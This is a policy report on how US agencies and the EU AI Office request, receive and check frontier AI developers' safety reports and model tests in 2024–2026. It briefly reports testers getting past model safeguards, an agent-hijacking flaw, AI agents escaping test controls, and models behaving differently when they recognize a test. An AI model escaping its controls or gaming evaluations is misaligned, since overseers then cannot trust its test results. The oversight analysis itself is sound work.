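President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. He used Executive Order 14148, which revoked a list of Biden's orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had proposed its rule to carry out section 4.2 of the rescinded order, so the rule lost its purpose. There is no sign that BIS issued a final version, and it is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew the proposal. This makes little practical difference to developers, because a proposed rule doesn't bind anyone.

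What happened to the 2024 answers is unknown. Trump's order canceled Biden's instructions to Commerce, but it didn't repeal the Defense Production Act, so the Act's limits on disclosure should still have applied to information that companies had already handed over. BIS may have kept the answers, passed them to another agency or never looked at them again. Even if BIS kept them all, they would be of limited use to a reviewer today because they describe the models and plans of early 2024, and the quarterly updates that would have kept them current never began.

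## What does the US federal government examine now that reporting is voluntary?

Federal officials now mostly examine the models themselves, and only with the developers' permission. The main examiner is CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which has completed dozens of evaluations, including some of models not yet available to the public. No federal office appears to have publicly described reading the developers' safety reports closely, so it is much harder to tell whether any of them does.

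### The first agreements and tests, 2024

On August 29, 2024, less than two weeks before BIS proposed its reporting rule, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which aren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

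Late that year the two institutes published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They measured how well each model handled biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tried to get around the safeguards that make Sonnet refuse harmful requests.

The American team gave both models 40 public cybersecurity challenges. Sonnet solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best model in its comparison group, which solved 35%. o1 solved 45%. The team got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known techniques. The institutes called their findings preliminary because more time or resources might have revealed more.

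These reports described what the testers did, which models they used for comparison and how cautiously to treat the results. The institutes reported their own measurements but didn't assess the safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had written about the same models.

### A new mandate and more developers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. At an awards ceremony in May, Lutnick had said that companies would have somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

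The center changed its name again in the fall of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center also compares American systems with foreign ones, looks for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems, and works to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The same office tests American companies' products and promotes those companies' interests overseas, so its staff can still test honestly but have a reason to hesitate before publishing an embarrassing result.

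In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new mandate. This brought the number of developers with publicly announced agreements to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't name the models or publish a list of results. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it, and someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could obtain that answer. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and CAISI can run some tests in classified facilities.

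### Public findings on Chinese models

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's list of publications, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

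Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Both of the 2026 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test them and hasn't promised to keep anything confidential. Its tests of unreleased American models are more likely to produce results it has good reason to keep secret. But the 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 show that the government can publish useful results about American models too.

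In August 2026 members of Congress asked why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November the center had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House arrangement had also changed and that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think a closer relationship could bring the center more prominence and money.

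The center still publishes guidance on how to run tests. On November 24, NIST asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that a model adds to what a person could already do. There was still no common standard for measuring it when Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report. Officials could compare a developer's trial with a finished standard.

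In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISI. Many of the questions could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and the best ones answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. These results come from Scale's tests and don't show what CAISI found in its own confidential evaluations.

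### Does CAISI read developers' reports?

CAISI's staff have probably read many of the safety reports that companies publish, since any competent tester would want to know what the developer had already tried. The agreements provide for "information-sharing", which could include confidential drafts. But NIST's announcements describe access to models, and CAISI's list of duties doesn't include reviewing developers' reports. CAISI may review them confidentially, but it hasn't published a judgement on any of them or a count of the questions it has asked about them.

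Even a very good test can leave a report's main argument unexamined. Suppose CAISI receives a version of a model without safeguards and finds that it can help a novice make a dangerous chemical. The developer may already acknowledge this in its report, but argue that release is still safe because the safeguards block nearly all such requests and employees catch the rest. CAISI's result would be consistent with the report but would not show whether that argument is sound. Checking the argument would also require testing the safeguards, finding out how often the monitoring misses a request, and asking what employees do when they receive an alert.

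Testing a model can expose only some of the errors in a developer's report. Testing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wouldn't have revealed the miscounted survey answer that METR found in Anthropic's evidence. But if a company reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks and CAISI gets 50% with better tools, the company has probably underestimated the model. An official still has to compare the two results and ask the company to explain the difference. Neither Commerce nor the developers have documented CAISI doing this routinely.

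### The classified cybersecurity test

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It brought the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, into the evaluation of frontier models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer that takes part would go through three stages:

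1. It asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

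The order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was extremely good at hacking, the order would give it no power to delay the release.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the detailed framework. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. The framework may include requests for safety reports as well as models, but the order mentions only access to models. Thirty days could be enough for a review if companies provided those reports too. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in 29 days, although it had already reviewed an earlier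 report of the same kind.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models cross it, with no outside check. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. This would add some time and cost, but it would let a second group of experts look for errors in a test that the public can't see.

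### What Washington added in the fall of 2026

Officials and lawmakers started several efforts after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at other companies. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can already force a company to hand over its safety documents.

| Initiative | Power to demand documents | Will officials read developers' safety documents? |
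|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | The published milestones don't require it |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Possibly, for a report on AI risks |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, under existing law | Probably, if they are relevant to the investigation |
| AI Safety Board bill | None unless Congress passes it | Not under current law |

#### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times) reports that the companies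 would also try to stop their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force and that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

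On December 3, officials and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January. Each company's board should "aim to" have an independent committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

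An auditor with access to internal documents and employees could do a real technical review. But the auditor will work for the company, and none of these milestones requires it to share its findings with the government or the public. The incentives are the same as when Anthropic chose METR, except that METR published its criticisms. How much outsiders learn will depend largely on contracts that the companies and auditors have yet to publish.

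At the same meeting, officials repeated a government assessment that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment is a rare public conclusion about something AI developers found, but it does not address the companies' safety reports.

#### Jay Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

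The task force coordinates federal policy and deals with companies, consumers and other groups. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the task force would look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance as a model, because regulators there worked with the industry to find ways to measure risk. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027.

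The force's members may ask for developers' safety reports while they prepare their own. That could produce good policy advice even if no one checks a particular company's claims. El Cronista noted in October that nothing the administration had released gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

#### The FTC inquiry and the proposed safety board

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and it can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It hasn't announced which of these powers it has used in this case.

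If the FTC demands safety reports, its staff will probably read them closely, but investigators usually want to know whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. For example, if a company tells customers that its tests run in a secure environment while its internal reports describe repeated escapes, the FTC could compare the two statements without deciding how dangerous the escapes were. A company that honestly reported weak evidence and drew a bad conclusion from it might face no consequences.

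The FTC generally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without publishing its findings. Ferguson's role on the task force is awkward because he leads an agency that is investigating AI companies while helping to coordinate a policy that relies on their cooperation.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. The board could give technical reviewers a permanent place in the federal government. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether its staff could demand unredacted reports and question the people who wrote them, and whether they had to publish their conclusions. Congress has not passed the bill, so it doesn't yet require any official to read a developer's report.

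### Is voluntary testing good enough?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it has given the government access to models. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations without any legal power to compel developers, and companies gave it unreleased models with their safeguards removed. BIS had that power in 2024, but its only documented result is that it received companies' answers. Agreements are also quicker to change than regulations. CAISI renegotiated its partnerships after its mandate changed, while BIS's proposed rule lost its legal basis before it could take effect.

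Companies may also be more candid with testers that can't punish them, and quicker to invite them in. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and later described the work publicly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June executive order, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

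The company that most needs scrutiny may be the least willing to accept it. A developer can refuse to take part, hand over a model too late for proper testing, or decline to answer a question about its report. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the voluntary order. Newsday reports that Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

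Voluntary incident reporting has the same weakness, because a careful company that reports every near miss might look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA asked developers to tell CAISI and the NSA when AI agents escape their controls or come close to doing so.

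The lack of any duty to publish is a separate problem. Jake Taylor, who set up the federal AI testing center, argues for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Without them, he writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), AI capabilities will keep growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. But Max Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, told FedScoop that models learn from widely distributed tests, so a good test has to include questions they haven't seen. CAISI could keep the questions secret and still publish its methods, the overall scores and the names of the models.

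CAISI could ask for the right to publish a summary as a condition of each agreement, which wouldn't require a new law. METR persuaded companies to give up their right to approve its *Frontier Risk Report*, and CAISI can offer developers classified facilities and specialists from across the government in return. Some developers might refuse, but the public would at least know which ones.

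## What must developers send to the EU AI Office?

The AI Office receives documents that CAISI can only ask for. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, and to report serious incidents. Most of these developers have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to sending the office their safety framework and a detailed Model Report. They can release a model without waiting for a response.

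### Notifying the Commission

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold that BIS used in 2024. The European Commission describes the Act's threshold as under review.

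*Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Training on this scale requires developers to reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run starts.

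The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that this includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. Developers can estimate compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. An official can quickly check this arithmetic but can't tell from the notice whether the company used 10,000 chips.

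A developer can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk even though it is above the threshold. It must submit its arguments with the notice and base them on the model's specific characteristics. Evidence that the model is clearly weaker than the most advanced ones could persuade the Commission. Evidence of good safeguards generally won't, because the Commission considers that safeguards can make a systemic risk acceptable but don't remove the model from the category. The Commission must reject arguments that aren't well enough supported. The developer has all the duties while the Commission decides, and if the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on that date.

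The Commission can also put a model in the category, even one below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons.

The Commission treats every version that a developer builds from the same large training run as one model, even if the developer sells a later version under a new name. A product launched in 2026 may therefore belong to a model that was on the market before August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring those older models into compliance. Outsiders may be unable to tell which products fall under the 2027 deadline, because they would need unpublished details of the training.

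### The safety framework

A safety framework is a company's general rulebook for assessing and limiting the risks of its models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists what the framework must contain. The company must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached so far. The company must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that reaches a new tier. It must also state who is responsible for managing risk and whether governments have any influence over the decision to release a model.

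The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Every framework has to cover four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. But companies define their own risk tiers, so two companies could set quite different thresholds for a dangerous hacking ability. An official who has both frameworks can ask the company with the looser tier to justify it.

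At least once a year, a company must also assess whether it has followed its own framework, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. The Code commits the company to sending the AI Office the framework and any updates, but not this assessment, so officials may have to ask for the list of breaches.

### What officials can check in a Model Report

The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security laws require them.

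The report describes the model, how the company trained it, its expected uses, and which versions will be available. It also explains how the company wants the model to behave, including which topics it should refuse to help with. Without running the model, an official can compare all this with the notification and with reports on earlier models, and may notice that a version is missing. To check whether the model refuses what it should, the official has to run it. An ordinary customer account would be enough to test the public version, but testing a version with fewer safeguards would require the company's cooperation or a formal demand for access.

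The company must then justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. An official can examine this part most thoroughly on paper, because it is an argument. Suppose the framework sets the next cyberattack tier at a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and the new model scores 57%. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak tests and later improvements in the model, so the official can ask why three percentage points are enough. Checking the 57% score itself would require testing the model. The company must also list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the official can watch for these after release.

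The report must include all relevant test results and explain how the company ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can show an official what the questions look like and whether the scoring makes sense, but they are much less useful for finding occasional faults. If a software bug spoils one run in ten, there is about a 59% chance that none of the five samples will come from a spoiled run.

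The Code requires testers to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. The report should describe what the testers tried, so an official can spot an obvious omission, such as a hacking test in which the model had no hacking tools. But the official can't tell from the report how much better the model would have done with those tools, and the scores don't show whether the model behaved differently because it recognized the test.

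The section on safeguards describes how each safeguard works and its known limitations. An official can look for a risk that has no safeguard, or a filter that the company tested only against simple tricks. To try to get past the filter, the official would need access to the model. That access wouldn't help much in checking claims about security, such as who can copy the model's weights. The company must specify which attackers it is defending against, including at least insiders and a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. To check that defense, an official would need to inspect the company's systems or have a good report from an outside security firm.

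Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the company couldn't find anyone qualified despite searching early. In the Model Report, the company must include any available reports from these evaluators and explain why it chose them. An official can compare their results with the company's and check how much time and access they had. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. Evaluators can send the details of their access directly to the AI Office, so the official doesn't have to rely on the company's description. If the two sets of results conflict, the official may need a third test to find out which is right.

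These evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, whereas Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews. The Code also bars evaluators from depending financially on the company, which is stricter than requiring only that they work for someone else. The company still chooses its evaluators.

Each updated report must list what has changed and why, with a version number and a date. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than an earlier one. They must update sooner if something seriously weakens their case that the risk is acceptable. An official can compare the old and new reports, which would reveal a rewritten test or a dropped safeguard even if the company left it off the list. A change in the model's behavior that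 the company never noticed would appear only if someone ran both versions of the model on the same tests.

### Documents the AI Office has to request

Companies keep other technical documents but send them only when the AI Office asks. Under the Code's safety chapter, these include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards. Companies must also be able to show how they made their key decisions about risk. An official who finds a gap in a Model Report could use these records to see whether the company did the work but summarized it badly, or never did it.

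The Code's separate transparency chapter adds a standard form for every general-purpose model. The form includes the model's size, its training data, and the energy and computing power it used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The company must keep the completed form for at least ten years. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they present systemic risk.

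### Reporting serious incidents

The Code's deadline for an initial incident report depends on the kind of harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
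| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. In the first report it describes the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and its own response, but it can leave the root cause analysis until later. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

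An official can check from the report whether the dates are consistent and whether the proposed fix addresses the stated cause. Confirming that cause is harder and may require the kind of deeper investigation METR called for after the Hugging Face attack.

Developers have no separate deadline for reporting a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss may require a developer to update its Model Report, and the developer must mention patterns of near misses that seem connected to a serious incident. But the AI Office may never hear about a near miss that doesn't affect the developer's case for release.

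### An example from notification to incident

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans its first model above the threshold. On January 12, 2026, it works out that training will take about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Its documents would be due by the following dates.

| Date | What the company does | What it owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | Calculates that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notification by January 26 |
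| February 23 | Approves its safety framework, four weeks after notifying on the last possible day | Unredacted framework by March 2 |
| September 1 | Releases the model | Model Report by the same day |
| October 9 | Completes an updated report because the model will soon be able to operate a computer | Updated report by October 16 |
| October 12 | Releases the new version | Nothing further |
| November 19 | Learns that someone has stolen the model's weights | First incident report by November 24, then an update by December 22 |
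| January 15, 2027 | Resolves the incident | Final incident report by March 16 |

If the company contested the classification in January, it would still have to meet the other deadlines while the Commission considered its arguments. After the theft, it would probably also need to update its Model Report, because its case for release depended partly on keeping the weights secure.

Officials could receive documents after users receive the model at two points. The company can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, on September 22 in this example, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must first send an interim report with its reasons for judging the risk acceptable and any developments that change the wider risks from AI. Officials might therefore have the company's argument for three weeks before they receive the full test results.

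The AI Office also might not see the October update in time to raise a concern before the new version is released. The company must finish its assessment and report before the release on October 12, but it has until October 16 to give the AI Office access to the report.

### What signing the Code changes

Every developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives a developer a more predictable way to show that it complies. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. It may also count a company's commitments in the company's favor when setting a fine, according to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. But following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance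 with the law, according to the Code itself.

A company that doesn't sign the Code may avoid its exact format and timetable, but it still has to report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about them.

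By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, the one that requires Model Reports. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek weren't on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation.

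Euronews reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025. The Commission doesn't explain on its page why the later list is shorter. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the Commission cautions that some signatures take a while to appear.

### What stays confidential

The European Commission requires developers to submit their notifications through EU SEND, a secure online platform. Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information, applies to the information they send under the Code's safety chapter.

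The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but leaves room for argument about when publication is "necessary". Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish summaries of reports on models that are no riskier than an earlier one, or publish their incident reports.

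Article 52 requires the Commission itself to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Such a list shows the public which models have the extra duties, but not whether their developers have sent reports or how good those reports are.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has "received information" from developers since August 2025. The document does not include the number of notifications or Model Reports.

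### Does the AI Office have to approve or answer a report?

A company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its Model Report or reply to it. The Code sets no deadline for officials to read the report and doesn't require them to comment or record a judgement. They can ask questions, and since August 2026 they have had powers to enforce the rules.

The closest thing to a required decision comes much earlier, when a developer contests its model's classification. The Commission must reject the developer's arguments if they aren't good enough, so it has to judge them. That decision covers whether the model belongs in the category, not whether it is safe to release.

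Submitting a Model Report has consequences for later models even if the AI Office never responds. Once a company has judged a model's risks acceptable and the office has received the report, the company may use that model as a "safe reference model", provided it knows the model well and has no other good reason to think the risks are unacceptable. If its next model scores no higher on relevant tests and seems no riskier, the company can skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates. The office must have received the first report, but the Code does not require anyone to agree with it. An uncaught mistake in that report could therefore become part of the case for the next model.

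## What has the AI Office asked developers, and what has it found?

The AI Office questioned developers informally for a year before it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Officials were still analyzing the companies' answers in November. By early December, the office had not published a conclusion about any developer's safety report or announced a test of any model.

The AI Act's timetable caused the change in August 2026. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. During that year, a developer that ignored the office's questions risked little beyond harming its relationship with its future regulator.

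### A year of informal dialogue

In that first year, the office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", its name for informal exchanges with developers about how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The office also used them to get developers to improve their practices.

In a dialogue, an official could ask a company's safety team why it was comfortable releasing a model that scored just below the next risk tier. The team might explain its reasoning, run another test or set a wider margin in the next report. Such an exchange could be as thorough as METR's correspondence with Anthropic, and faster than a formal letter. But if the company gave a vague answer, the official had no way to require a better one.

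Mätzler calls supervision in this period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he saw some of this supervision from the companies' side. Cooperation is useful because a company is more likely to admit doubts about a test to an official who is trying to help. But an official who helped a company choose a method may later find it awkward to reject that method.

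The Commission has not published the number of dialogues, the companies involved or the questions its staff asked. The dialogues seem to have worked with some developers but not with others. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained that the new safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had a very close dialogue with some of them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Those informal exchanges had apparently provided enough of the same information. Other companies had not responded to informal questions about copyright, and the Commission sent them formal ones.

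Signatories of the Code of Practice also meet as a group. Their March 2026 meeting covered risk forecasts and manipulation, which every signatory's safety framework should address. Group meetings are useful for discussing problems that no company has solved, such as how to measure a model's ability to manipulate people. But few companies would describe weaknesses in their safeguards in front of competitors, so these meetings are poorly suited to examining one company's evidence.

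### The dispute over access to Claude Mythos

The AI Office's weak position became obvious in the spring of 2026, when EU officials wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that had not been released to the general public. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the office had held discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access. In early May, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to discuss the model's risks, reportedly objecting to the short notice.

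OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, made the offer in writing and said OpenAI wanted to help defend European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. Politico reported on May 11 that the two sides were in talks.

That is a different purpose from checking a developer's safety report. Someone defending a power company wants to use the model to find weaknesses in the company's software before an attacker does. An examiner wants to know whether the developer measured the model's abilities correctly and whether its safeguards work. The same access might serve both purposes, but only if the examiner could run the right tests and had enough time.

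AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told a parliamentary committee on May 6 that "in our analysis of the model, we have seen it presents significant capabilities". Her office had no access to the model, so its staff must have relied on documents, published results or other people's tests. Those sources could easily support such a general conclusion, but they would not have shown whether Anthropic had underestimated the model.

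Other speakers at the hearing were less worried about access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, pointed out that companies were already finding and patching vulnerabilities with less sophisticated models. He expected a painful few years but no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted Europe to keep working on basic cybersecurity whichever model came next. Both points are reasonable, but they are about Europe's defenses and don't help anyone judge Anthropic's claims about its model.

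By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, Agence Europe reported. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so ENISA's experts could have passed on what they learned. Neither this offer nor OpenAI's has led to a published EU evaluation. As long as access was voluntary, each developer could choose which public body saw its model and what that body could use it for, much as American developers do with CAISI.

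Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier promised in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect in August. The Commission has not announced a formal demand for access since then.

### What the office can do since August 2026

Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission exercises them through the AI Office.

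1. Article 91 covers requests for information. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to a law-firm note, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
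2. Article 92 covers evaluations. If the information is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself and require the developer to provide access.
3. Article 93 covers corrective measures. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Article 101 covers fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

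The maximum fine would be €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. The WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, warns that a developer can be fined for refusing access or giving inaccurate information. The Commission could therefore punish a developer for obstructing a review without first proving that a model was dangerous.

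These powers address the biggest weakness of METR's reviews and CAISI's tests, which is that they depend on the developer's consent. Using the powers still requires judgement, because an official has to notice that an answer is inadequate before asking for more. A polished but mistaken answer may never lead to an evaluation.

The Commission expected the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify after August, and it planned to use its powers where dialogue was not enough. According to Mätzler, the office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on top of the models. Employees and customers can use these to tell officials what a developer has left out. Several groups had asked BIS for something similar in 2024.

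#### Does a company have to answer?

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU law often distinguishes a simple request from one the Commission makes by formal decision, and the difference affects what happens to a company that does not reply.

The Mondaq note says companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems, the products built on models, but can be fined for misleading replies. It describes requests to model developers separately, as demands under Article 91, which Euractiv reports companies are legally obliged to answer. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

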